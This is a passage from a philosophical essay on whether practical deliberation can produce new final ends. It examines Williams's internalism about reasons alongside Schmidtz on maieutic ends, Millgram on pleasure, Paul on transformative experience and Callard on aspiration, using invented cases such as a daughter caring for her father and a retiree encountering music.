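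This dispute matters less to Williams's view than to Sinhababu's. Williams counts patterns of emotional reaction as part of a person's motivational set, S, so he could say that Roberta reasoned from her S whichever side is right.

### Desires that come from reasons

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), questions whether finding a desire behind every action would support Hume's followers. He distinguishes unmotivated desires, such as hunger, from motivated ones, which people arrive at by deliberating. Philippa Foot illustrated his point with a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. On Nagel's view, saying that this man wants not to be hungry tomorrow may only mean that the prospect of hunger moves him to go shopping. His desire would then be, in Nagel's words, "only a logically necessary condition" of his being moved, and the cause would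 be his recognition that he has a reason to shop. If that is possible, the man with the medicine could come to want his health because he saw a reason to want it, even if he had no relevant desire beforehand.

In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden complains that Foot, McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all relied on this short passage, and that it cannot support the views they based on it. As he sets out the argument, the statement that I do something because I believe it will bring about a certain result entails a second statement, that I desire that result. Nagel infers that the second statement adds nothing to the first, so we need not suppose the desire is a separate cause. Pigden replies that this does not follow unless our ordinary concept of desire leaves causes out, which he doubts. By analogy, if a man has sunburn, it follows that he has been in the sun, even though the sun caused the burn.

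Pigden concludes, rightly it seems, that Nagel has at most refuted one bad argument for Hume's view, which infers that a desire always came first from the fact that everyone who acts has a desire. Nagel himself says only that it is not obvious that every motivated desire has another desire behind it. Nagel has shown that Sinhababu's principle needs a defence, which Sinhababu tries to provide, but he has not given an example of a desire that came only from recognizing a reason. Phan thinks the lack of a proof of Hume's view is enough to leave open the possibility of external reasons, because nobody has given grounds for denying that a rational person's desires can respond to beliefs.

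The Humean explanation also has a gap. King, discussing Sinhababu's theory, asks how desires and beliefs combine. Korsgaard raised a similar problem by describing a being who knows the means to its ends but is not moved to take them.

Suppose, though, that Sinhababu is right that reasoning can produce a new desire only if some desire is among its premises. In his own treatment of Roberta, the new desire is instrumental, since she wants suffering to stop and the boycott is a way of stopping some of it. But his principle also allows a new desire that is not for a means to the old one's object and that outlasts the old one. To find out whether people ever reason their way to such a desire, we have to look at particular ways of reasoning about ends.

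### Deliberating about a vague end

In 1962 the philosopher Aurel Kolnai published "Deliberation is of Ends", a title that contradicts Aristotle's remark that we deliberate only about means. He thought that working out what would bring about a result is a theoretical question about causes, and that practical reasoning starts only when we consider which ends to pursue. Williams agreed that working out the causal means to an end is not in itself practical reasoning.

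People need to think about their ends partly because those ends are often too vague to act on. Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, uses the example of Aramis, a transport system on which French government bodies and their main contractor spent about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, enter a destination and travel there without changing trains or stopping on the way. Anyone who commutes in heavy traffic might want that built, but no supplier could bid to make a part because nobody had yet decided what the system was. The designers had to finish deciding what they wanted before they could look for means to it.

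Wiggins finds the same kind of thinking in Aristotle, who says that people's choices reveal their characters better than their actions do. Wiggins thinks this is because choices express a person's idea of the end. A self-indulgent man's choices show what he mistakenly thinks a good life consists in. On this reading, people wish for something because they think it good, and do not think it good just because they wish for it. Rethinking what is good might therefore lead a person to wish for something else. Deliberation could then do much more than fill in details, which conflicts with Sinhababu's principle unless the premises always include some desire, perhaps the desire to live well.

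Henry Richardson has given the most detailed account of how such deliberation could be rational. In *Specifying ends*, Richardson (1994) admits that showing that people deliberate about ends might be a merely verbal victory, since a critic can reply that they do not do so rationally. He takes the critic seriously because he accepts a form of internalism about reasons himself. His answer starts from a relation between ends that he calls specification, which he distinguishes from both applying a rule by deduction and finding means. Deduction needs a premise that covers every case. Richardson denies that people's ends cover every case to begin with, so a person can qualify an end without giving it up.

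She still needs a non-arbitrary way to qualify it. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* proposes that she choose the version that best fits all her other ends, and rely on her trained perception of the situation to make her aware of them. The paper presents this as a reconstruction of Aristotle's practical wisdom.

An invented example shows how the method might work. Miriam wants to be a good daughter to her eighty-year-old father, who lives alone. She has always taken this to mean doing what he asks. Last week he fell in the kitchen, and he has asked her not to tell her brother, who checks on him during the week. Miriam also wants to be honest with her brother, to keep her father safe, and to keep her teaching job in another city.

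If she treated "a good daughter does what her father asks" as a rule without exceptions, she would have to keep the secret or give up the rule. Looking for means doesn't help her either, because she is no longer sure what she is trying to achieve. So she tries out other ideas of what a good daughter does. For an afternoon she acts on the idea that a good daughter keeps her father safe, even against his wishes. Then she takes a full kettle out of his hands and sees how humiliated he looks. She realizes that she cares about his pride too, and that a version of her end that ignored it would fit badly with the rest of what she cares about.

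Next she considers whether being a good daughter means helping him keep running his own life. This suits his pride, and it doesn't require her to leave her job. It does less for his safety than moving him into a home would, but a handrail and an alarm would help. It also changes her view of the secret. She now thinks he has the right to decide what to do about his own health, but not to decide for her brother, who might be the one to find him on the floor. She tells her father that her brother has to know, and offers to let him break the news himself.

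Miriam's new end is some distance from her old ones by the derivation test. She reasoned from what she already cared about, but those concerns did not entail the result, and another daughter who shared them might have given more weight to safety without making a mistake. The result is mixed on content. Helping her father to run his own life is her version of being a good daughter, as a comedy club was Nora's version of an entertaining evening. But Nora's plan only added detail, while Miriam's end now requires her to refuse what her father asked, which she would previously have counted as a failure.

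By the dependence test, Miriam has not gained a new final end. If she wanted to help her father only because a good daughter would, she would have no reason left to help him once she stopped caring about being a good daughter. She might keep helping because she had come to respect his independence for its own sake, but fitting her ends together would not explain that new concern. Specification by itself seems to extend old ends, sometimes in surprising directions.

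This verdict is less informative for wider ends. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* extends the method to a person's ultimate end, the one that includes all the others. Suppose a man used to think that living well meant getting rich and now thinks it means having friends. We could call this an extension, since he still wants to live well. The dependence test does not help here, because it is hard to imagine him giving up the aim of living well and hard to check what would remain if he did. Yet he now pursues different things and would give up his old aims for them. For ends this wide, content is the better guide, and by that test he has changed his end a good deal.

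Schmidtz doubts that people who deliberate in this way are deliberating about their final ends. A man can think about whether to wear the maroon tie without thinking about whether to wear a suit, and someone can decide what kind of exercise to take without asking whether to exercise. The objection works well for suits and exercise, because people know roughly what those are before they start, but less well for Aramis, where deciding what to build was most of the problem. Still, the French would not have learned from a finished design whether they wanted the system. At most they might have discovered that no version fitted their budget and their other plans, and given up the idea.

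### Choosing an end and pursuing it

In Schmidtz's own proposal, a person can choose a new final end in order to achieve an old end that is not just a vague version of the new one. As a teenager, Kate wanted only to settle on some career, and she now pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz argues that surgery can be a final end for her even if she chose it in order to have a career, because why she chose it and why she pursues it now are separate questions. This is his reply to the natural objection that surgery would then be only a means to having a career. To call surgery a final end is to say only that she pursues it for its own sake, which leaves open how she acquired that end and whether acquiring it served some other purpose.

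He gives himself as an example. He writes partly because he loves writing. Developing that love may have been what got him a job at a research university, and he may even have known at the time that good things happen to people who love to write. He finds it implausible that his reason for acquiring the love had to remain his reason for writing, since he would then lose interest in writing on the day he retired.

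Scott MacDonald suggested a subtler objection to Schmidtz. Anyone who chooses something as a final end must think it good in itself, and that is also her reason for pursuing it, so her reasons for choosing the end and for pursuing it are the same. Schmidtz answers that this is at best a claim about human psychology, and probably a false one, because adopting an end often changes how people feel about it. A student who is lukewarm about every subject might choose philosophy because she expects to find it worth studying for its own sake once she has studied it for a while.

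As MacDonald's objection brings out, people can't always adopt a final end just by deciding to. If someone offered a teenager a large sum of money to care about stamps for their own sake, she could not simply decide to care. She could buy an album, join a club and hope that she came to care. Schmidtz accepts that people often grow into their ends by habit, as they grow to love a person, and that this is not a simple act of will. So Kate's deliberation takes her as far as medical school, and her years there may be much of what makes surgery a final end for her.

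Kate may have reasoned her way to a new final end, or only into a process that gave her one. If a man who hates vegetables takes a pill that will make him love them, his decision may be rational, but his new taste is not the conclusion of any reasoning. Kate's case is a better example of reasoning to a new end, because she can ask at every stage whether surgery is worth continuing, and can leave if it isn't. But what she learns from practising surgery comes from experience as well as deliberation, and Schmidtz's argument does not separate the two. He claims only that final ends can be rational "as choices, not as ends per se".

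### Why the old end drops away

Kate achieved her maieutic end of settling on a career when she chose surgery. She will pursue that end again only if she tires of surgery and wants something else.

This makes maieutic ends unusual. A means usually becomes pointless when the person no longer has the end it served. But Kate's training still has a point when she no longer has a career to choose, because she has achieved that end by choosing one.

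Schmidtz grants that Kate still values having a career, but he distinguishes valuing something from having it as an end, by which he means something to pursue. He values his car all the time, for example, but it becomes something to pursue only if he parks it on a hill and the brake fails. Kate already has a career, so what she pursues is not a career but the particular goals of a surgeon.

The distinction is a good one, but it does not settle whether surgery passes the dependence test. To apply the test, we have to imagine Kate giving up her old end, which is different from achieving it. She might inherit a fortune, come to think that having a profession is overrated, and stop valuing careers altogether. If she would then be happy never to operate again, surgery was just her way of having a career. If she would still want to operate, she has a new final end. Presumably there are surgeons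 of both kinds. Schmidtz needs only some of the second kind, since he wants to show that rational choice of a final end is possible, not that it happens in every choice of career.

### A chain with nothing left over

On the ordinary view of means and ends, we justify each end by a further one until we reach a final end, where justification stops. Schmidtz adds further links. Kate had a reason to choose surgery because choosing it was a way of settling on a career. She had a reason to settle on a career because this, like marrying or contributing to her community, was a way of finding something to live for. Schmidtz treats finding something to live for as the overarching maieutic end that includes all these narrower ones.

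He builds three models from this material, which differ in where justification stops. In the simplest, people just want something to live for, and nothing justifies this end. The model gives a rationale for most final ends, but not for this one. Williams thought such a gap was unavoidable, and wrote that some reason in the chain has to be one that "holds itself up", with no further reason behind it.

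The next model gives a reason for wanting something to live for. People with something to live for have a stronger will to survive, which improves their chances of surviving. Here Schmidtz takes the desire to survive as given, since it is part of human biology.

But he doesn't think the account of survival can stop there, because the will to live varies in strength and can fade. In his example, if Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, he would just plan to eat something else, but when he expects them to take away his desire to live, he has himself tied to the mast. People who want to survive also want to keep that desire, and this drives them to find things to survive for. Once they have found them, survival has a new purpose. Kate now needs to stay alive to operate on her patients and be with her husband.

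This gives Schmidtz his last model, in which the links form a circle. Kate has reason to survive because survival is a means to her final ends. She had reason to choose those ends because choosing them gave her something to live for, and she had reason to look for something to live for because having it would help her survive. Every end in the circle has a justification. Schmidtz compares the original survival instinct to a launching pad, which has served its purpose once the rocket leaves. He thinks Williams pictured it as the foundation of a building, which has to stay in place. Other desires could also serve as the launching pad, such as a desire for happiness or a dread of boredom.

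### Whether the new end is still a means

The models revive a problem that seemed solved. Kate's teenage aim of settling on a career ended when she achieved it, but her wider aim of finding things to live for may never end, since she may still want more to live for even with a career and a husband. So perhaps she pursues surgery as a means to this wider aim, which is her only final end.

Schmidtz's first answer is that people can already have enough to live for, and so should sometimes turn down a new project. He does not want to rely on this, and his better answer concerns Kate's husband. When Kate was single, she wanted somebody to share her life with and used to say that there were plenty of fish in the sea. She chose a man and became devoted to him, and then he died in a car accident. If her devotion had been only a means of having someone to live for, it should have ended when it no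 longer served that purpose, and she should have looked for a replacement. She cannot do this, because the emptiness in her life is no longer one that just anybody could fill.

Kate knows that her husband can no longer give her anything to live for, yet she does not regard her love for him as a mistake. This is good evidence that she loved him for his own sake, and that her grief is not just a habit that has outlived its purpose. When people notice a habit of that kind, such as reaching for a light switch where it was in their old house, they stop and think no more about it.

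Schmidtz also explains why a person would let herself become so devoted. Kate's husband and career give her a great deal to live for partly because she has stopped thinking about how much they give her. She could not get the same benefit if she still treated them as means. Similarly, Schmidtz says that a student who declares that all she wants is to be happy sounds like someone who has yet to find anything to live for, since people become happy by pursuing other things they care about.

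Kate can therefore have a final end that is new by the dependence test, even though she reached it from her own S. Sinhababu's principle allows this, because the premises of her reasoning included a desire to settle on something. Williams's view also allows it, because he required only that deliberation start from what already motivates the person, as Kate's did. Her new end is not a detail or consequence of her teenage wish, which going into law would have satisfied equally well.

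### Whether the circle justifies anything

Schmidtz's last model is harder to accept. A lonely man might start a feud with his neighbour over a hedge, and the feud might improve his health by giving him a reason to get up in the morning. He might then take care of himself so that he lives to see the hedge come down. Each link in this circle has the kind of justification Schmidtz describes. Survival serves the feud, the feud gives the man something to live for, and having something to live for helps him survive. But this doesn't show that the feud is worth pursuing.

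The difficulty may lie in the individual links. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that having an end does not by itself give a person reason to take the means. It favours the view that reasons for an end are also reasons for the means to it. For example, the suffering of the sick gives Kate reason to heal them, and therefore to study anatomy. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, notes that recent interest in the subject owes much to arguments that reasons for means presuppose ends worth pursuing. If this is correct, reasons have to enter the circle from somewhere before the links can pass them on. Otherwise each of Schmidtz's ends would depend on the next for its reasons, and there would be no reason to pursue any of them.

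Schmidtz says the circle is not vicious because its links have empirical content. Having something to live for strengthens people's will to live as a matter of fact, not by definition. This distinguishes his circle from an argument that assumes its own conclusion. But it supports only the claim that these ends promote one another, and the man with the feud could say the same of his. Schmidtz also argues that once we have justified every link, we have justified the whole chain. Someone who thinks reasons must come from ends worth having will deny that Schmidtz has justified any of the links.

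Schmidtz does have ways to criticize a choice of ends. If Bob aims to be high on drugs all the time, he will weaken his ability to pursue anything else, and other people will no longer be able to depend on him. A chess grandmaster may be completely satisfied with his life because his devotion to chess has withered his capacity to care about other things. Kate should not make jazz guitar her career if everyone who hears her finds it intolerable. Similarly, we might tell the man with the hedge that he could have had more to live for. But all these criticisms concern how much an end gives a person to live for, and Schmidtz says an end does this to the extent that pursuing it makes her feel she is doing something important. By that standard, the feud is an acceptable end if it is absorbing enough.

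So the circle should not persuade anyone that Kate's ends are substantively rational, in the sense that she has good reason to have them whatever she wants. Schmidtz might not mind, since he set out to show that ordinary reasoning about means can bring people to new final ends, and he says that other kinds of rationality may exist. The simplest of his three models, which leaves one end without a justification, is enough for his purpose.

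### People who want no further ends

The simplest model requires the person to want something to live for, or at least to have some desire that would lead her to look for it. Schmidtz concedes that his argument does not apply to people with no desire to live, unless they have another desire that can play the same part. He contrasts human beings with *Homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of economic theory, who wants to maximize profit because economists have stipulated that he does. *Homo economicus* considers how to make a profit but never whether profit is worth having, and he has no maieutic ends. Unlike people, he doesn't have to work at believing that his goals are worth living for.

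Schmidtz's argument makes Williams's test harder to apply to people who do have maieutic ends. The man who needs the medicine does not care about his health, and nothing else he cares about depends on it. But suppose he would like to find something to do with his time. He could settle on rowing, which would require him to be well, or just as reasonably on chess problems, which he can do in bed. Schmidtz thinks that such choices are often underdetermined, and that at some point it becomes more rational to pick something than to hesitate further.

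If the man would make no mistake by choosing rowing, there is a sound deliberative route from his S to taking the medicine, and another that does not lead there. Williams's condition, in its 2001 wording, requires only that such a route exist, so it no longer rules out his having a reason to take the medicine. It is less clear whether he has one before he has chosen anything. Even if he chooses rowing, health will be a means for him and rowing the final end. If he does not want something to do with his time, and is neither bored nor unhappy, Schmidtz's account gives his deliberation no starting point.

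## Imagination, new experience and learning to value

Schmidtz's account explains how people reach new final ends only when they already want something that would lead them to look for one. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams says that people can also acquire desires through imagination. They can lose desires this way too, since someone may want to bring something about only because he has not properly imagined what it would be like. Williams counts both changes as effects of deliberation, whether the person imagines things unaided or with other people's encouragement, and he thinks they matter in politics as well as in private life.

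Suppose Walter, a retired surveyor with good hearing, is indifferent to music and has no wish to be different. He knows that other people cry at concerts, and he doesn't suspect them of pretending. A friend offers him a spare ticket to hear a string quartet. Does Walter have any reason to hear the music, and could he come to care about music for its own sake by thinking about it?

### What imagining the concert could do

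Suppose Walter imagines the evening. He pictures his friend, whom he has not seen since the spring, telling stories in the interval, and finds that he wants to go. Imagination has only made his friend's company, which he already wanted, more vivid, and he would stay at home if his friend fell ill.

Walter might think about the music instead. His friend has told him that the four players take up one another's tunes and alter them. This reminds him of old maps, which he loves because he can see one surveyor correcting another, and he begins to look forward to the concert. He did not want to hear a quartet before, and hearing one is not a means to anything else he wanted. But he was already disposed to enjoy seeing people build on one another's work, and by imagining the quartet he has discovered that it might appeal to this disposition.

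Imagination might also give him a disposition he did not have. Suppose the comparison with maps does not move him, but he spends the winter reading novels about musicians. He imagines their lives so often that by spring he is moved by a musical phrase that would have bored him in the autumn. Nothing he was disposed to enjoy in the autumn explains this change. If being disposed to acquire a new disposition counted as already having it, most people would be disposed to enjoy almost anything.

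It can be hard to tell whether imagination has revealed a disposition or formed one. We could ask whether the same phrase would have moved Walter in the autumn if he had listened as attentively, but nobody can go back and check. Walter's own judgment may be unreliable, because someone who has come to love a thing can easily feel that he was always ready to love it. The difference matters because, if imagination forms a new disposition, Walter is more likely to gain an end that is not an extension of an old one, but it is also less clear that he reached it by deliberating.

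### Where reasoning shades into conversion

If forming new dispositions counts as deliberation on Williams's test, Walter may have a reason to hear the quartet even though nothing in him responds to music, because a winter of reading the right novels would make him want to. But other novels might have made him love bullfighting, or made Owen Wingrave love the army, and the right film might soften the cruel husband. Nearly every reason that externalists ascribe to people could turn out to be internal, and the test would rule out very little. It would no longer settle the cases for which Williams wanted it, though it would not be quite as empty as the trivial versions of internalism that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

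Suppose instead that forming new dispositions does not count as deliberation. The test still limits which reasons a person has, but some new ends arise outside deliberation. In the autumn Walter has no reason to hear the quartet, and by spring he may have one, though no reasoning produced the change.

Williams accepts that his account leaves the limits of deliberation unclear, and says that a theory of practical reasoning should preserve and explain this unclarity. Practical reasoning is imaginative, and he sees "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". Since we can think of the deliberation more or less ambitiously, it will sometimes be vague whether a person has a reason. Williams thinks this vagueness is a problem only for his opponents. They want to accuse people who ignore external reasons of being irrational, so they need to say precisely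 what irrationality is.

He is right that a concept can have borderline cases and still have clear ones. A traveller who works out that the train is cheapest has clearly deliberated, while a man whose tastes change after a blow to the head has not. The vagueness also fits the way people talk. Walter's friend may tell him that he has a reason to come because he would love it, without being sure that he would. Williams thinks that many apparently external claims are optimistic internal claims of this kind.

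But Williams uses his test mainly to deny that people have reasons, and vagueness about what deliberation includes makes those denials less secure. To say without qualification that the cruel husband has no reason to stop, Williams must hold that the man would not come to care even on the broadest view of deliberation. He could seldom know this about a real husband, though he can stipulate it about an imaginary one. His demand for precision is also not a problem for externalists such as Scanlon, who can defend external reasons without accusing anyone of irrationality.

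Even a critic who accepts that there is no sharp line can ask what makes one change of heart more like reasoning than another. Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, suggests that a person needs a conversion to reach a new outlook if it includes judgements that he could neither see to be true nor reason to from his old one. Faulkner calls this prospective unintelligibility. For example, before his conversion on the road to Damascus, Saul could understand what the followers of Jesus claimed, but not how they could believe it.

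Another of Faulkner's examples, from Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope*, is harder to classify. Plenty Coups was the last great chief of the Crow, a nation of nomadic hunters in North America. A Crow warrior showed courage by planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it, or by striking an enemy with the stick before defeating him. When the Crow moved to a reservation, they could no longer show courage in these ways. Guided by a dream about the chickadee, a bird that learns from others, Plenty Coups came to think that courage lay in listening and learning what the Crow had to do to keep their lands.

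Faulkner treats this as a conversion, since a man trained from childhood to connect courage with the stick could hardly have reasoned his way to the new idea. Yet Plenty Coups still wanted to be brave and wanted his people to survive, and the Crow already trusted dreams to reveal the order of the universe. We could also say that he worked out a new version of an old end, as Miriam did when she reconsidered what it meant to be a good daughter. The example supports Williams's claim that there is no fixed boundary. It also suggests placing cases along the continuum by how much the person's existing concerns contributed to the change. By this measure, Walter is closer to reasoning when he thinks of his maps than when he reads novels all winter.

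Williams's test would be imprecise even if deliberation did not involve imagination. *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason* argues that his view is also vague because a person's S can itself be indeterminate. Walter may have been restless since he retired, and there may be no fact about whether he wants company, an occupation or a change of scene. Even by strict rules, no one could then reason from this restlessness to a definite conclusion about the concert.

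### Learning from pleasure

Walter could also use the ticket and see what happens. Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, argues that people who unexpectedly enjoy something can learn from the enjoyment that it is worth wanting, much as they learn facts by looking.

His main example is an acquaintance called Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after office plants. One tree had lost almost all its leaves, and she tried to save it because replacing it would cost her employer a lot. She pruned it, cleared away the dead material, watered it and applied rooting hormone. It recovered, which she found "a big thrill", and she came to care about trees. She concluded that she liked using her skill and perseverance to bring living things back to health, and that her next job should involve such work.

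Millgram compares this with looking in a refrigerator. Someone who opens the door and sees milk comes to believe that there is milk inside, without inferring it from anything else he believes. Some beliefs must arise in this way, or every justification would need a further justification. Millgram thinks that pleasure plays the same role in practical reasoning. It is a judgement, not inferred from other judgements, that what one is experiencing is desirable. This judgement can be mistaken, as a quick look can, and Millgram gives the drug addict's pleasure as an example. A person can generalize from several of these judgements, as people generalize from observations.

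Displeasure can be informative too. Millgram describes Pat, a dancer who supported herself as a waitress in New York. She started each job with enthusiasm, but soon came to hate it and got herself fired. She eventually realized that she was crying all the time, and took this as a sign that she was doing the wrong thing. On the first day of another job, she quit before taking an order.

A follower of Hume might say that Michelle had always wanted pleasure and merely found a new way to get it. Millgram answers by comparing pleasure with conviction. Inquiry usually leaves people with firmer convictions, but they inquire to find the truth. Someone who wanted only to feel convinced, and knew that he could not help believing well-groomed young men with attaché cases, might seek them out. They would soon stop convincing him, because he would know why he had chosen them. Millgram thinks pleasures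 also become hollow when people stop taking them as signs that anything is worthwhile. Michelle can examine her own motives without losing interest in trees, which suggests that she cares about the trees themselves.

This is a good answer to the claim that pleasure was her only end. But an internalist can reply instead that Michelle was already disposed to enjoy this kind of work. Williams can then say that she had a reason to work with living things before she saw the tree, and that she discovered this reason by reviving the tree. That seems plausible. A friend who knew her well might have told her to try gardening, and the friend would have been right.

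However, the reply must limit what S includes. Michelle, as she was that day, was disposed to be thrilled by reviving a tree. She may also have had the capacity to learn to love opera through five years of study. If S includes every such capacity, almost anything could give her a reason, and the test becomes trivial again. Internalists should therefore include only what a person is ready to enjoy as she is now, not what she could be trained to enjoy.

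Within that limit, Williams and Millgram can agree about Michelle's reasons. They would disagree if Millgram took her pleasure as evidence that tending trees is desirable whatever she is like, but he does not seem to. He considers the objection that people agree about what they observe more often than about what they enjoy, and replies partly that different things are desirable for different people. Something must then explain why tending trees is desirable for Michelle and not for a colleague who finds it a chore, and the obvious explanation is that only Michelle is disposed to enjoy it. Millgram took up the dispute with Williams directly three years later, in *Williams' Argument Against External Reasons* (1996).

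Even if the internalist is right about her reasons, Michelle has gained a new final end. She could not have derived it from her old ends and what she knew about trees, because she also had to know how she would react to reviving one. The end would survive if she stopped caring about her employer's costs, and it is not a more detailed version of saving money. She reached it partly by reasoning, since she generalized from one tree to living things and drew a conclusion about her career. But she reasoned from an experience that deliberation alone could not have given her.

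Walter might be surprised in the same way. He could go to the concert for his friend's company and find that the slow movement grips him. If he is bored, that will be only weak evidence that music is not for him. Millgram points out that people often need background knowledge to observe things. Someone who had never seen a milk carton could look in the refrigerator and not realize there was milk in it. Walter may be in a similar position with a string quartet. He might have to train his ear for a long time to hear what other listeners hear, and at first he might feel little pleasure by which to judge his progress.

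### Choosing to be changed

Suppose the training would take two years and turn Walter into someone who travels across the country to hear Schubert and finds his evenings with maps rather dull. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot rationally assess some changes of this kind in advance. Her best-known invented example is an invitation to become a vampire. Paul (2019) says that you can know as much beforehand as any human can and still not know what being a vampire will be like. Her main real example is having a first child.

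Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person in two ways. It teaches him what something is like, which he could not have learned without the experience, and it also changes what he cares about most. Villiger (2024), in a survey also called *Transformative Experience*, explains why she thinks this is a problem for rational choice. On a standard account, a person assigns a value to each possible outcome of an option, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. In symbols,

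EV(A) = Σ P(o | A) × V(o),

where A is the option, o is each of its possible outcomes, P is probability and V is value. He then chooses the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of a $100 bet with an even chance of winning $105. The bet is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50, so it is slightly better than not betting.

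The calculation requires a value for every outcome. Paul argues that part of this value comes from what the outcome will be like to live through, and that assessing that part requires imagining the experience. She thinks nobody can imagine a kind of experience they have never had. On this view, Walter cannot work out what a life full of music would be worth to him. He also has to choose between his current preferences and those he would have after the training, since he cares nothing for Schubert now but would then care a great deal.

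Many philosophers think that people can know enough to make such choices. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. It seems rational to look, even though you do not know what you will experience. Other philosophers point out that people can learn something about parenthood by caring for a much younger sibling, or by imagining a longer and more demanding version of babysitting. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli, which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones.

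Paul replies that someone who relies on other people's reports is not choosing on the basis of what the new life will be like for him. She thinks choices as personal as parenthood should be authentic, which requires people to judge the value of the experience for themselves. But a choice can be rational without being authentic in this sense. If Walter trusts his friend's judgement that he will love music, he may be choosing sensibly even if he cannot yet imagine what he is choosing.

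Recent introductions still present the problem in much the way Paul did. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) asks how people could estimate the value of an experience that will change what they value. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* (April 2026) says Paul denies that such decisions can be rational on two grounds, that people don't know what the experience will be like and that it will change how they value things. The mystery box shows that the first ground is not enough by itself, but the change in values is harder to deal with.

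On Williams's view, ignorance alone does not stop a person from having a reason, because the test takes account of relevant facts he does not know. The imagined adviser can know exactly how Schubert will sound to Walter in two years. But the adviser has to start from Walter's present S when deciding how much it matters that Walter will love music if he takes the training. New vampires might all be glad they accepted the invitation, but their gladness would be a poor reason to join them if becoming a vampire caused it. Parfit's case of future agony was simpler, since the man was going to mind the agony without first becoming a different sort of person.

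Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should give some weight to the values he has at each time in his life and choose the option that does best overall. Paul objects that this treats the person's future self as if it were someone else. The person also has to choose the weights. Walter should take the training if he gives his later tastes enough weight and stay with his maps if he gives them very little, but his present motivations may not settle which weights to use.

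Paul's solution is that people can rationally choose a transformative experience if they want to discover what it will be like, whether it turns out well or badly. Villiger reports the objection that if the unknown value of an experience can outweigh everything else, it can outweigh the value of discovery too. The desire for discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options. Still, a person who has this desire can deliberate from it, and Williams could readily include it in S. Walter lacks this desire. In his case, Paul's argument shows only that he cannot assess the change by imagining it and adding up the values, not that training his ear would be a mistake.

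Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested that people can approach a large change reasonably by making it more gradual and easier to reverse, as couples do when they live together before marrying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether each small step could be rational even if a single large one could not. Agnes Callard's work on aspiration is directly relevant to this possibility.

### Working to care about something

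*Economist Tyler Cowen (George Mason) talks to philosopher Agnes Callard (Chicago)* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, quotes Callard asking how people get themselves to care about things they do not yet care about. Someone taking a music appreciation class might say she is taking it because classical music is great, but she presumably needs the class because she does not see its value yet.

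Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, distinguishes two ways of improving one's values. A self-cultivator becomes a more coherent version of the person she already was, as Miriam did, while an aspirant acquires new values. In *The Problem of Self-Creation* (2018), Callard considers why acquiring new values can seem impossible. If a person's new values are continuous with her old ones, she does not seem to have changed. If they are not, it is hard to see how she could have changed herself.

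In *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, Katsafanas (2019) describes Callard's example of two music students, whom he calls Brad and Jane. Both want good grades. Brad would be happy to get one without learning to appreciate music, but Jane would not, because she wants to value music for its own sake. She does not yet value it that way, so she has to force herself to listen to symphonies, and she promises herself chocolate or daydreams about entering a concert hall as a music lover.

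Callard says that Jane acts on a proleptic reason. Williams also used "proleptic" for blame that anticipates a reason the person blamed does not yet have. One side of Jane's reason is something that appeals to her now, such as the grade, and the other is the value of music, which the person she is trying to become will appreciate. If Jane said she was listening only because music is valuable, she would be claiming to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard also denies that we can just add the two reasons, because that would describe a music lover who is, strangely, taking a music appreciation class.

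In the chapter *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard concludes that proleptic reasons are not internal, because learning to value something new cannot consist in satisfying values one already has. She does not think Williams's broad view of deliberation helps, because a beginner cannot use imagination to acquire a value she cannot yet appreciate.

Katsafanas doubts that aspiration requires a new kind of reason. He once detested running but wanted to enjoy it. He liked being outdoors, clearing his mind and facing a challenge. As he kept running, it became easier, and he began to notice things he had missed, such as the satisfaction of controlling his fatigue. Eventually he loved running itself. He had ordinary reasons to continue at every stage, although those reasons changed as he changed.

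He also points out that ordinary reasons do not always combine by simple addition. An athlete may want to beat strong opponents, and neither difficulty alone nor winning alone would satisfy him. He could get the first by tying his shoes together and the second by playing against children. Jane cannot fully explain what she is after, but she can say that people she respects value music and that she would like to understand why. Many people act for reasons they understand no better than this.

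Katsafanas seems right that Jane has ordinary reasons to take the class, and Williams can accept them all as internal. Jane is curious about music, trusts certain people's judgement, and is dissatisfied with how little she appreciates what they hear. All of this belongs to her S. Callard herself compares two women who enjoy music equally, one of whom is content with this while the other wants to appreciate it more, and says that only the second has a reason to take a music appreciation class. The two women differ in what they want, as Williams would expect.

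Callard is also right that this kind of learning can produce a value that was not already there. Jane wants to find out what other people hear, but she could find out and still not love music. If she comes to love it, her love will not be just a more detailed version of her curiosity, and it can continue after her curiosity is satisfied. Kate similarly came to pursue surgery for its own sake after looking for a career, but she knew roughly what having a career meant, while Jane has little idea what loving music would be like. So music can become a new final end for Jane even though her learning began from things she already wanted.

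It is less clear what makes this process rational as a whole. Jane can give a reason for each step, notice whether she is making progress and stop if she is not. But a lonely boy who joins a gang for company may have reasons much like hers at each step. He respects the older members, who can teach him, and wants to understand what they see in fighting. He makes himself take part, gradually learns to admire toughness, and ends up enjoying violence. If we think Jane has learned to appreciate something and the boy has been corrupted, we are relying on the judgement that music is worth loving and violence is not. Callard can use this judgement to explain the difference, because she treats the value of music as part of Jane's reason. Williams can call the boy brutal, but his test does not show that the boy made any mistake in deliberating.

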